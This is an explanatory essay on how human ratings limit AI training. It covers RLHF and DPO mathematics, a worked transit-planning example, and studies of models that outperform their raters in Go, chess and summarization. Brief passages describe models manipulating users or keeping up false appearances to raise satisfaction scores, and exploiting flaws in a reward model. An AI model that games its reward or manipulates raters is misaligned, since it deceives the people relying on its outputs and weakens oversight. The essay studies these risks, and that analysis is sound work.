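# The limits of human judgment as a training signal for AI systems that may exceed human ability

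## Where a learning system's training signal comes from

Machine learning is the practice of building software that improves from data, rather than having a programmer write out every rule. Such a system adjusts itself using labels, scores or rewards that measure how well it is doing, which researchers call the training signal. In a game, a program can supply this signal by counting points. But no program can score most of what people want from AI systems, such as useful answers or sound advice, so developers ask people to rate the output. These ratings shape much of how present-day chatbots behave. Relying on human ratings becomes harder as systems grow more capable, because the raters may understand the work less well than the system that produces it. For some kinds of work, it also takes years to find out whether the result was good.

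Theoretical work on machine learning usually assumes that a training signal is available. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) points out that the signal has to come from somewhere, and that a system trained on the wrong one can learn behavior nobody intended.

### Learning from answers and learning from scores

In supervised learning, the developer gives the system examples that pair an input with the right output: a picture of a printed character, say, and the name of the character. The system guesses, a formula measures how far the guess fell from the label, and the training procedure shifts the system's internal settings to make that distance (the "loss") smaller. The computer scientists Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, write the goal as finding the rule h with the smallest expected loss:

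Σ D(x) · L(y, h(x))

Here x is an input, y its label, D(x) the frequency of x, and L the penalty for answering h(x) when the label is y. The labels are the formula's only standard, so the best possible rule is the function that produced them. If a person produced them, a perfect learner reproduces that person's labeling. Barto and Dietterich also allow for a human judge who makes occasional errors, so that the labels scatter around the underlying function. If the loss is squared error, the best prediction is then the average label for that input, and individual errors cancel out.

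Reinforcement learning is used when nobody can supply the right answers but a person or a program can score attempts. Barto and Dietterich illustrate it with a caller who walks around looking for mobile reception while watching the signal bars. Each reading measures only the current spot. The caller can't tell from it where the best spot is or which way to walk, so they have to try different places, including bad ones, and remember the good ones. In symbols, every location x has a reward R(x), and the learner looks for the x where R is highest without ever seeing R as a whole. In AI, the "locations" are outputs or actions, and the policy is the trained model, seen as a rule for choosing among them.

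A reinforcement learner can find solutions that no teacher has found, but it has no independent way to detect errors in its reward signal. If a bad solution mistakenly receives a high reward, the learner will settle on it.

### Who or what can produce the signal

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) opens by classifying tasks by the source of their training signal. The paper is mainly about a training method called iterated amplification, but the classification is useful on its own.

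An algorithmic signal comes from a program that either scores the system's behavior, for instance by checking who won a game of Go, or generates correct examples to learn from. A human signal comes from a person who either demonstrates the task, for instance by labeling an image or steering a robot by remote control, or judges the system's attempts. Some tasks are "beyond human scale", meaning that no program can score them and a single person can neither perform them nor take in enough of the situation to judge the system's behavior. The paper gives an example for each of the six combinations of these three categories with the two kinds of learning.

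| | Algorithmic | Human | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Image classification | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

"Well" is in quotation marks because a program can detect a collision or time a journey, but a passenger has to judge whether the driving was considerate. Long-term prediction is in the supervised row because a right answer will exist one day, but nobody has it during training. Designing a transit system has no single right answer, even in retrospect. Some designs are better than others, but people who agree on every fact may still weigh cost against coverage differently.

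Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2018 that most machine learning practice fell into the same categories as image classification and game playing, and that researchers were only beginning to explore reinforcement learning from human judgments. That technique has since become standard as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy to score well on a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings. Training on algorithmic signals has also become more common. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that learn mathematics and programming from automatic checks, in which a program compares an answer with a key or runs generated code against tests.

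Their survey also blurs the line between the first two columns. Yang and colleagues count an answer key as human supervision, even though a program does the scoring, because somebody had to supply an answer for each new task. The key can score any number of attempts at one problem, but it can't be used on a different problem. They report less progress on the right-hand column, where reliable rewards for open-ended work remain hard to obtain and people cannot keep up with the volume and difficulty of what the models produce.

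Christiano and colleagues accept that a person might judge economic policy "in the very long run" by looking at growth over several years, but they object that such feedback is very slow to learn from. For transit, they put the delay on each new data point at ten years.

In the same paper's experiments, small networks needed tens of millions of correct examples to learn toy procedures such as finding the shortest path through a graph. By comparison, four government reviews of American transit schemes covered 81 projects in total. The latest review was the Federal Transit Administration's *Predicted Versus Actual Impacts of Capital Investment Grants Projects* (2021). The projects opened between 1983 and 2015, at a rate of two or three a year. The two figures are not directly comparable, since a modern language model starts with far more knowledge than a toy network and may need many fewer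 examples, but two or three results a year are very few for any learner.

### Doing, judging in advance and judging afterwards

The word "human" in the middle column covers three abilities that discussions of AI training often conflate. People can do the task, which yields demonstrations for a model to imitate. They can judge a proposal before anyone acts on it, which yields ratings. They can also judge a proposal after someone has carried it out or tested it, which yields an outcome signal, a reward based on the results.

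A person may be able to check the result of a task without being able to perform the task well or judge the steps along the way. A chess novice, for example, can recognize checkmate but cannot play at master level or tell whether a knight sacrifice on move twenty is brilliant or a blunder.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) bases its argument on the difference between judging an action before and after seeing its consequences. Experts make a "prejudgement" when they rate a health assistant's advice or a proposed experiment without seeing what comes of it. The paper contrasts this with rewards "grounded" in consequences. For example, an expert who judges a cake by its recipe is prejudging it, while a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty supplies a grounded reward. A grounded reward can therefore still be a human opinion, as long as the person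 forms it after the event.

For many tasks, the distinction between judging an output and judging its results hardly matters. A person who labels a photograph has no later result to wait for, and a passenger feels a jerky stop at once. But with a transit plan, the two judgments are years apart, and different people are good at different parts of the work.

A planner may be able to design a competent rail line, with its route, stations, timetable and budget, without being able to predict how many people will ride it. *Capital Investment Grants Program* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, gives the accuracy of forecasts for the projects in the Federal Transit Administration's latest review. About 86% of the projects finished within 10% of their predicted cost, but only 48% had ridership within 20% of the prediction. The same sponsors predicted costs well and ridership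 poorly on the same projects, so judging a plan in advance takes more than one ability.

A city councilor may be the planner's opposite, unable to design a line but quick to notice that the proposed one bypasses the hospital. A commuter who can do neither will still know, a month after the line opens, whether the trip to work got shorter.

A commuter's verdict covers only one journey, however, and judging the results of the whole system also takes skill. Sponsors of American transit projects collect ridership data two years after opening, according to the Federal Transit Administration's *Before and After Studies Report to Congress*, because service, running costs and passenger numbers need that long to settle. Even then, some results can remain unclear, as they did for London's Elizabeth line, a cross-city railway that opened in May 2022. Transport for London's *Evidencing the value of the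 Elizabeth line* traced about 35% of the line's demand to passengers who had switched from other rail services. A further 38% was either new or came from sources that the analysts could not identify. The data did not allow them to separate new trips from trips that people used to make by car, bus, bicycle or on foot, a distinction that matters in judging whether the line was worth building. A later evaluation estimated that there were 71,000 additional trips on an average weekday, as Huseyin (2025) reported in *Transport use in capital driven up by Elizabeth line's popularity* in December 2025, more than three years after the opening. The wider economic and social effects take even longer to emerge, according to Transport for London's *Update on measuring benefits and impacts* (2023), which set out the evaluation program.

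A person can have any one of these abilities without the others, and each supports a different kind of training. Calling a task "too hard for people" therefore doesn't specify which kind of training the difficulty rules out.

### Errors, proxies and checkable rewards

Call the quality of an output by the standard that matters its true value, whether or not anybody can observe it. A rating can miss the true value in two ways, and a simple sum keeps them apart:

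rating = true value + systematic error + random error

Averaging raters' scores reduces random error but not systematic error. Random error differs from case to case, as when one rater is tired or another misreads a line. Systematic error recurs in the same direction, as when every rater favors longer answers. Suppose that raters' independent errors are typically 20 points on a 100-point scale. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so averaging a hundred raters reduces it to about 2 points. If all hundred also score confident prose 15 points too high, the average still includes the full 15-point error.

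Transit forecasts are a real example of human judgments that tend to err in one direction. None of the ten earliest federally funded projects in the Federal Transit Administration's reviews reached more than 76% of its predicted ridership, and the average was 42%. If the forecasts had been as likely to be too low as too high, the chance of ten shortfalls in a row would have been roughly one in a thousand. Later groups of projects averaged 67% and then 75%, so the forecasts improved but were still too high on average. The earlier reviews had to use forecasts made for twenty years ahead, which makes the comparison less certain. Sponsors also submitted their forecasts with applications for money, so some of the optimism may have been meant to win funding. A model trained on these forecasts would learn the same bias, whatever its cause.

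A proxy is an easily measured stand-in for the true value. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. The two may well go together in ordinary conditions, but a system trained by reinforcement learning to maximize satisfaction scores may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Outcome signals can also be proxies. Ridership, for example, is a real outcome, but it doesn't directly measure whether a city is better off.

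The most convenient outcome signal is a verifiable reward, which a program can compute immediately, for example by running a test or checking a proof. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei says a task is easy to train on when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked by how good they are. He observes that checking a solution is often far easier than finding one, as with a sudoku, but can also be harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but it would take years to learn whether it benefits a population. A transit plan is also much quicker to propose than to evaluate, and people may not agree on what a good result would be.

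### The two claims

The first claim is that a model trained to match human ratings can approach human performance but not surpass it. Silver and Sutton state this most strongly, writing that reliance on prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling" because the system cannot discover better strategies that the rater fails to appreciate. Their "usually" leaves room for exceptions. It is also unclear whether the limit is how well people do the work or how well they judge it. If people judge a certain kind of work better than they do it, a ceiling at the level of their judgment could be well above anything they could produce.

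The second claim is that a system cannot learn which of its proposals work when results take years to appear or cost a great deal to observe. Christiano and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there was then no way to learn such tasks "much better than a human". Silver and Sutton are more hopeful, and expect the world to provide plenty of signals once AI systems can act in it. Their list of signals includes likes and sales, which arrive within hours, but also economic indicators and measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, which may take years to reflect a change of policy.

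The difficulty depends on both claims. If ratings in advance were good enough to train on, nobody would need to wait for the trains to run, and if the results came quickly, the quality of the ratings would matter much less. In Christiano and colleagues' example, a developer comparing two transit designs has only human judgments that "may be very far from optimal" or outcome data that arrive ten years late.

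## What a model learns when its reward is a prediction of human ratings

In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to people's choices between outputs, then train the policy against it. We can use the formulas for these two rounds of training to work out what a policy can and cannot learn from predicted ratings.

### From human choices to a reward model

Before RLHF begins, a chatbot has usually learned to predict the next word in a large body of text and then to imitate demonstrations. Good demonstrations are expensive to collect, and qualities such as tact or creativity have no single correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Raters therefore see two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one.

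The survey takes an example from PRISM, a collection of people's reactions to answers from many language models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources because political positions can change. The rater preferred the Ramaphosa answer, perhaps for its accuracy, its caveat or its fuller wording, but the comparison data include only the choice.

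The reward model r gives every output a number. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that produces a single score. A standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, connects the scores to the choices:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers each one is 50%. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Fitting adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 points to every score would not change the predictions.

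Under this formula, the size of a preference depends only on how consistently raters choose. Suppose that 95% of raters mildly prefer plan a to plan b, while 73% think plan c is far better than plan d. The mild preference produces the larger gap, 3 points compared with 1. Liu and colleagues note that the formula also assumes raters share the same underlying preferences, so it treats a split between two groups with different values the same as one caused by carelessness.

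Some researchers relax this assumption by giving each rater a reliability parameter, which is higher for people whose choices follow the shared scores more closely. This can reduce the influence of careless raters. It could also reduce the influence of a rater who correctly sees merit in a proposal everyone else dislikes, because the formula measures reliability only by agreement with the shared scores.

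The method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) ran three processes in a loop, all at the same time. The policy acted and learned from predicted rewards, people compared pairs of short segments of its behavior, and the reward model learned from all the comparisons made so far. People could therefore compare only the kinds of behavior that the policy was already producing.

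### The policy that training aims at

In the second round, the training procedure looks for a policy π that maximizes:

expected r(y) − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

Here y is an output and π₀ is the starting model. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's outputs. It is zero when each output is as likely under the policy as under the starting model, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts too far from the starting model may learn to produce outputs that the reward model scores too highly.

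This problem has an exact solution for each prompt:

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives the solution by rewriting the quantity to be maximized, which comes to:

β · log Z − β · D(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on the policy, so the optimum is where the divergence from π* is zero, which happens only when the policy equals π*. Developers approximate this optimum with many small updates because Z is a sum over every possible output.

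The solution depends on the starting model's output probabilities, the predicted ratings and β, but not on the true value of any output. The derivation is valid for any reward function, including a wrong one. As β decreases, the policy moves away from the starting model and concentrates on the outputs that the reward model scores highest. The formula multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that increases with its predicted rating, so an output that the starting model almost never produces needs a very high predicted rating to become common.

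*Direct Preference Optimization* uses the same solution to train the policy without a separate reward model. Rearranging the solution gives the difference between two outputs' rewards in terms of the probabilities that the policy and the starting model assign to those outputs. Developers can put those probabilities into the sigmoid formula and train the policy directly on the human choices. This saves a round of training, but the policy still learns about quality only from the raters' choices.

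### Rubrics and AI judges

Developers no longer need a new human judgment for every output they score. Yang and colleagues sort current methods into five levels by how much people must keep contributing during training. At the lowest level, people judge each output. At the next, they supply an evaluator once and reuse it. At higher levels, rewards come from sources other than human evaluation, such as agreement among a model's own sampled answers. At still higher levels, the system also produces its own tasks and environments.

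Reward models, rubrics and AI judges belong to the reusable level. A rubric is a written list of criteria, such as "explains the risks of the treatment". An AI judge is a language model that scores answers, often using a rubric. Once someone has decided that explaining the risks matters, the judge can apply that criterion to a million answers. The resulting scores replace r in the formula above, but Yang and colleagues still regard them as proxies for what the developer wants.

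An AI judge may apply a criterion better than the person who wrote it, since it can have relevant facts that a hurried rater lacks. But if the rubric leaves out what makes an unusual proposal good, applying it carefully won't help. A single judge also repeats its mistakes across everything it scores, whereas a hundred people make at least some different ones. Yang and colleagues warn of such correlated errors when feedback depends less on independent evidence.

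### Four proposals

Suppose a city can choose among four transit proposals, A, B, C and D, with true values of 5, 6, 7 and 9. Raters score A, B and C correctly but give D a 4, because its layout is unfamiliar and they don't foresee how well it would work. This error is systematic, so asking more raters would not correct it.

Planners usually produce A. A model that has learned from their work might output A 70% of the time, B 20%, and C and D 5% each. If the reward equals the rating, the exact solution gives the following results for two values of β:

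| Proposal | True value | Rating | Starting model | Trained, β = 1 | Trained, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 70% | 42.9% | 0.4% |
| B | 6 | 6 | 20% | 33.3% | 6.8% |
| C | 7 | 7 | 5% | 22.6% | 92.8% |
| D | 9 | 4 | 5% | 1.1% | under 0.001% |
| Average true value | | | 5.5 | 5.8 | 6.9 |

With the weaker penalty, the trained model nearly always proposes C. Its typical proposal is worth 7, while a planner's is worth 5. The model outperforms the planners whose work it started from because raters can recognize that C is better than A, even though planners seldom come up with C.

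The same training nearly eliminates D. Group relative policy optimization, one of the training algorithms that Yang and colleagues describe, shows how in a single update. The policy generates several outputs for one prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If a group contains all four proposals, the average rating is 5.5, so C gets +1.34 and D gets −1.34. The update makes C more likely and D less likely. If the rewards had been the true values, D would have received +1.52, the highest in the group.

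Neither a larger reward model nor more comparisons of the same kind would change this outcome. With these ratings, a rater who compares D with C will choose D about 5% of the time, and more data would only make the estimate of that 5% more precise. D made up one in 20 of the starting model's proposals, but with β at 0.25 it makes up about one in 175,000. If the comparisons came from the policy's current output, raters would hardly ever see D and would have few chances to change their minds about it.

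The example has only one kind of mistake, an underrated proposal. Overrated proposals cause a different problem, because training steers the policy toward them.

### The argument for a ceiling

Silver and Sutton's ceiling argument concerns proposals like D, whose benefits raters don't foresee and so can't reward. They argue that a system trained on human reasoning and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. A system trained on material from 1,000 years ago might have explained it in terms of gods, and one trained on material from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton conclude that a system without such contact with the world would become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge, and they propose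 basing rewards on consequences instead.

The argument is sound for D, but it does not establish how high the ceiling is. In the four-proposal example, the policy stops at C, two points above the planners' usual work and two points below the best proposal. If the raters had given D an 8, still a point too low, D would have been the top-rated proposal, with no ceiling below it. Rating errors matter here only if they change which proposal is rated highest.

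How much raters can judge in advance also matters. A mathematician who follows every step of a proof can know it is correct without waiting to see its consequences. The historical example comes from physics, where people needed experiments to choose between theories, so it applies better to transit planning than to mathematics. Silver and Sutton don't measure how often experts undervalue the best available strategy, so their "usually" is a judgment about which situation is more common.

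### Imitating experts at Go

The historical illustration combines learning from human ratings with learning to copy human answers. Copying limits a model's ability more than learning from ratings does, and the board game Go provides a direct test of that limit. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random moves and learned by playing against itself, using the winner of each game as its outcome signal. It played 4.9 million games in about three days.

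For comparison, the team trained a second network with the same architecture to predict moves from human games on KGS, an online Go server. They then tested both networks on professional games. The human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player defeated the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. A larger self-taught network, trained for 40 days, matched 51.3% of the professional moves, still fewer than the human-trained network.

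This follows from the loss, which penalizes any move that differs from the human's, even a stronger one. Matching experts and playing well are therefore different goals, and they conflict past a certain level. The results for predicting who won the professional games are less clear. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was better at this as well, but their table shows it with the larger mean squared error, 0.207 against 0.177.

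The comparison is limited evidence about human data in general. Amateurs played the KGS games, so the network was copying weaker players than the professionals in the test. The self-taught network also had a practically unlimited supply of new games, and a program could determine the winner of each from the rules.

Another program, AlphaGo Master, suggests that human data do no lasting harm if the system then trains on an outcome signal. Master used the same kind of algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but also used human games and hand-designed features. It beat the strongest professionals 60 games to 0 online. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89 games to 11, so the human material may have held Master back somewhat, but it didn't keep Master at a human level.

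None of these networks learned from people's ratings of Go moves, so the experiment doesn't test RLHF. Of the four proposals, a pure imitator mostly produces A, and a policy trained on ratings produces C. AlphaGo Zero is like a system that could build D many times and see the results.

### A theorem about human-bounded intelligence

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, claims to prove that human supervision imposes a limit that no increase in scale can remove. The paper compares two measures of a model's error. One is its true error, measured against the right answers, and the other is its error measured against the signals that people provide. The "Human-Bounded Intelligence" theorem makes three main assumptions:

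1. All information about the right answers that is available during training comes through human signals.
2. With enough data, training finds a model with the lowest possible error against the human signals.
3. The models that are best by the human signals differ from the models that are truly best, and even the best of them has a true error that exceeds the minimum by some amount γ greater than zero.

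According to the theorem, the trained model's true error will, in the long run, exceed the minimum by at least γ. This follows because training leads to a model that is best by the human signals (assumption 2), and every such model has a true error at least γ above the minimum (assumption 3). The remaining conditions are technical ones about limits. The proof does not use assumption 1.

The third assumption therefore contains the limit that the theorem is supposed to establish. In the four-proposal example, the assumption is that raters prefer C although D is better, and γ is the two-point difference between them. If the raters had given D an 8, the assumption would be false and the theorem would not apply. Whether raters' favorites differ from the best outputs is a factual question, and the answer may vary by task.

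Even where the assumption holds, the theorem doesn't limit a model to human performance, because it measures the model's shortfall from the best possible model, not from humans. For example, a policy that always proposes C has a shortfall of 2 and still does better than the planners.

Rodriguez Dominguez presents versions of the result in six mathematical frameworks, several of which also assume the gap in some form. The causal version gives a more informative reason for the gap. If people would give exactly the same signals whichever of two answers was right, no learner that relies on those signals can tell which one is. This would happen, for example, if a rater saw no difference between a safe drug and a slightly harmful one.

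Raters can prefer the best policy even when their bias varies from one policy to another, so the version for RLHF, which rules this out, is wrong as stated. If raters inflate every true value by half, the four proposals receive 7.5, 9, 10.5 and 13.5. The bias varies from 2.5 to 4.5 points, but D still comes first.

The experiments add little support for the claim that human ratings impose a floor on error. Reward models trained on 1,000 human comparisons predicted held-out human choices with 39.9% to 44.1% accuracy. Mixing in scores from a small language model raised this to between 44.0% and 46.5%. Both approaches did worse than guessing, which would give 50%, so the difference between them can't support the claim. In a test on school-level mathematics problems, replacing the human signal with one that marked each answer as correct or incorrect raised accuracy from 69.6% to 100%. That result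 was guaranteed, because accuracy meant picking the correct answer.

### How far raters agree

When the true value of the outputs is unknown, nobody can check directly whether raters' favorites are the best. Researchers often measure how much raters agree with one another instead, which is easier, but agreement can make ratings seem more or less accurate than they are. In the four-proposal example, all the raters agree about D and are wrong.

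In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labelers compared pairs of summaries and agreed with each other on 72% of the pairs in the training data. Taking the most common answer of three labelers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. If the labelers' mistakes had been independent and equally likely on every pair, a majority of three would have matched the researchers about 81% of the time. Shared mistakes could explain the difference, but so could some pairs being harder than others.

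The researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, 80% of the easiest, and 95% of those they had discussed together. Discussion may have revealed details that one person had missed, or led them to settle on a common answer.

Even experts can agree much less than this. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages. The responses came from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, the psychiatrists used a detailed rubric to score every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

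The study's main measure was the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses. Researchers commonly regard values below 0.40 as poor, and the values for the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the overall correlation from 0.269 to 0.525, which still rates only as "fair". Their scores differed most on responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least on those about ADHD.

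Much of the disagreement was systematic. For example, the psychiatrists rated how well each response made the chatbot's limitations clear. One gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, explaining in an interview that only an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, and not a professional, deserved a high score. A colleague thought it was enough for a response to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the responses that the more lenient one gave a 4. A reward model trained on the average of those scores, 3, would learn a compromise that neither psychiatrist had proposed. An AI judge could apply the rubric more consistently, but somebody would first have to decide which interpretation it should follow.

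The figures from Jafari and colleagues may overstate the problem for RLHF, because the psychiatrists gave absolute scores, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. If one rater is always a point stricter than another, their scores disagree but their rankings are the same. Strictness can't explain all of the disagreement, though. A rater who gives nearly every response a 2 provides almost no ranking, and the psychiatrists also differed in how they related one factor to another. With only three raters, the study can show that experts sometimes disagree this much, but not how often.

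The significance of such disagreement depends on the purpose of the ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters: they may extend the designers' judgments to new cases, provide evidence about some independent fact, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. Low agreement is a warning sign in the first two roles, but it is unsurprising in the third if raters represent a public whose members hold different values.

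The roles also affect whether a ceiling exists. Raters who predict too few riders for proposal D are mistaken, because ridership is a matter of fact. But the city's residents should have some say in how much extra ridership is worth in higher taxes. If their representatives give D a 4 because they consider it too expensive, then on the view that Coyne calls authority, the rating helps determine what counts as a good proposal, and a model that chooses C over D for that reason hasn't missed anything.

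## How models have outperformed the people who trained them

In the four-proposal example, a policy trained on ratings outperformed the planners whose work it had learned from. Researchers have seen the same in working systems, so the strictest version of the first claim, that a model can never outperform the people who supplied its training signal, is false. Several mechanisms produce these gains, and each works despite some kinds of human error but not others.

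### Recognizing good work without being able to produce it

The best-known early case comes from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, in which people's comparisons of short video clips were enough to teach a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, to do a backflip. The hopper moves by applying force at its joints. Hardly anyone could control those joints by hand well enough to make it flip, so a developer has no demonstrations to imitate. But a person can watch two clips and say which looks more like a backflip. Early in training, when neither clip contains a flip, the rater can still prefer the one in which the robot tips further backward.

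*Preference Transformer* (2023) extended the method to double backflips, using 300 human comparisons. A reward model that scored each moment separately failed because the number of rotations depends on what happened earlier in the jump, while one that considered the whole sequence succeeded. The raters could recognize a double backflip in both cases, so their skill was useful only when the reward model could represent what they had seen.

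Programs can score backflips too. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) compared its method with a hand-coded reward, taken from the 2017 work, that increased with the number of flips the hopper completed in a given time. The backflip is therefore evidence that people can teach a skill they cannot demonstrate, but not that they can supply a training signal no program could.

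People can write summaries, so summarization allows a direct comparison between a model and the people it learned from. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, raters preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to the reference summaries, which the posters had written. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that they did so 61% of the time. The model also outperformed much larger models that had only imitated the reference summaries. On news articles, which it had not trained on, its summaries were nearly as good as the human ones.

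The human standard was modest, since the summaries were quick ones that Reddit users, rather than professional editors, had added to their own posts. The model was also tested with the same kind of human judgment used to train it. If raters tend to prefer summaries that sound complete, the model would learn to write them, and its test scores would rise even if the summaries were no better.

Raters do not have to be very good for this mechanism to work. Suppose the quality of a writer's drafts varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. A perfect judge who picks the best of ten drafts will get one about 15 points above the writer's average. If the judge's ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with quality, the chosen draft will still be about 8 points above average, assuming quality and ratings are normally distributed. With zero correlation, the judge does no better than picking at random,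 and with a negative correlation, the judge does worse.

### When independent mistakes cancel

Combining several judgments can also produce a better answer than any one person would give. Suppose five raters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of the five are right, which has a probability of:

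10 · 0.7³ · 0.3² + 5 · 0.7⁴ · 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

If five raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 83.7% of the time, and a majority of 25 such raters would be right about 98% of the time. If all five err on the same cases, the majority stays at 70%, and adding more raters of the same kind doesn't help. Real raters usually fall in between. If the five give the same answer on half the questions and answer independently on the other half, their majority is right about 77% of the time.

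With only two possible answers, each rater must also be right more often than wrong. Five independent raters who are each right 40% of the time form a majority that is right only 32% of the time. When a question has many possible answers, raters can be right less than half the time, because the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. If 30% of people give the right answer and the other 70% split evenly among ten wrong ones, the right answer wins by 30% to 7%.

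### Imitating a crowd of chess players

Training a model to imitate many people can have the same effect as holding a vote among them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies this in chess, and defines transcendence as a model earning a higher average reward than the best of the experts who generated its training data.

If 40% of players find the best move in a position and the other 60% divide evenly among six blunders, a perfect imitator plays the best move 40% of the time, so it does as well as the average player. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an imitator can never beat the best expert if all the experts face the same positions equally often, because its expected reward is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest.

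Developers can change this after training by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favors its most likely outputs. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add to one. In the example, the best move has a probability of 40% at τ = 1, 73% at τ = 0.5 and 98% at τ = 0.25. As τ approaches zero, the probability of the most popular move approaches 100%.

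Zhang and colleagues drew on about one billion games from the online chess server Lichess. They trained separate networks on games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The training text contained each game's moves and result, but no ratings, rules or pictures of the board. The researchers rated the networks by having them play the chess program Stockfish at three strengths.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a few positions. In the first network's games, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in the average position and by more than 5 in some. This fits a familiar pattern among weak players, who play reasonably for a while and then blunder, each in a different way.

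The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. As evidence, they found that players' choices in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. Three datasets are weak evidence of a trend, however, and the network, which was fairly small and was not shown the board, may instead have been near its limit.

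A rating of 1500 is also well below that of strong human players. Zhang and colleagues say that their result is about removing errors, and that they have no evidence of a model finding solutions that a human expert could not.

### Combining what different people know

Voting fails when most people make the same mistake. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who do not know a subject often have the same misconceptions about it, and describes two ways a model trained by imitation can still outperform everyone in its training data.

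In "skill selection", the people who understand a subject write about it more than others do. Suppose 90 residents share a false belief about how tram signals work, and 10 engineers know better. If everyone writes one comment, the false account appears 90 times and the correct one 10 times. If each engineer instead writes 20 comments, the correct account appears 200 times and the false one still 90, so a model that gives the most common answer will be right.

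For two experts, a and b, Abreu and colleagues derive a condition that the training data must meet:

average of (rₐ − r_b) · (gₐ − g_b) > 0

Here r is how well each expert does on a question, and g is the chance that a training example about that question came from that expert. On average, the experts who do better on a question must also write more about it. An online forum where the least informed people post most often would not meet this condition.

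In "skill generalization", a model combines what different people know to answer a question that none of them could. For example, one person may know which town an inventor came from, while another knows which country the town is in. Neither can name the inventor's country, but a model trained on what both have written might.

Abreu and colleagues trained models on the writings of simulated experts about a fictional world. When each expert knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on the writings of 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly. With enough specialists who wrote mainly about what they knew, accuracy was nearly perfect even when each knew only 1% of the facts.

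Combining facts was harder. On questions that no single expert could answer, a model with one billion parameters was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step, such as the name of the town. The experts never wrote anything false, so this experiment does not show how well a model would combine facts from people who are sometimes wrong. Abreu and colleagues' framework also does not cover the discovery of new skills.

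### Extrapolating from ranked demonstrations

Ranked demonstrations can teach a model to do better than the best of them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, a method that learns from poor demonstrations as long as someone can rank them. T-REX fits a reward model with the same formula that RLHF uses for human comparisons, applied to the total reward of each demonstration. It then trains a policy on the fitted reward instead of having it copy the demonstrations. *SLOT-V* (2022), a study of how to make robot movements easy for observers to interpret, adapted T-REX by deriving the rankings from a legibility score rather than from people comparing clips.

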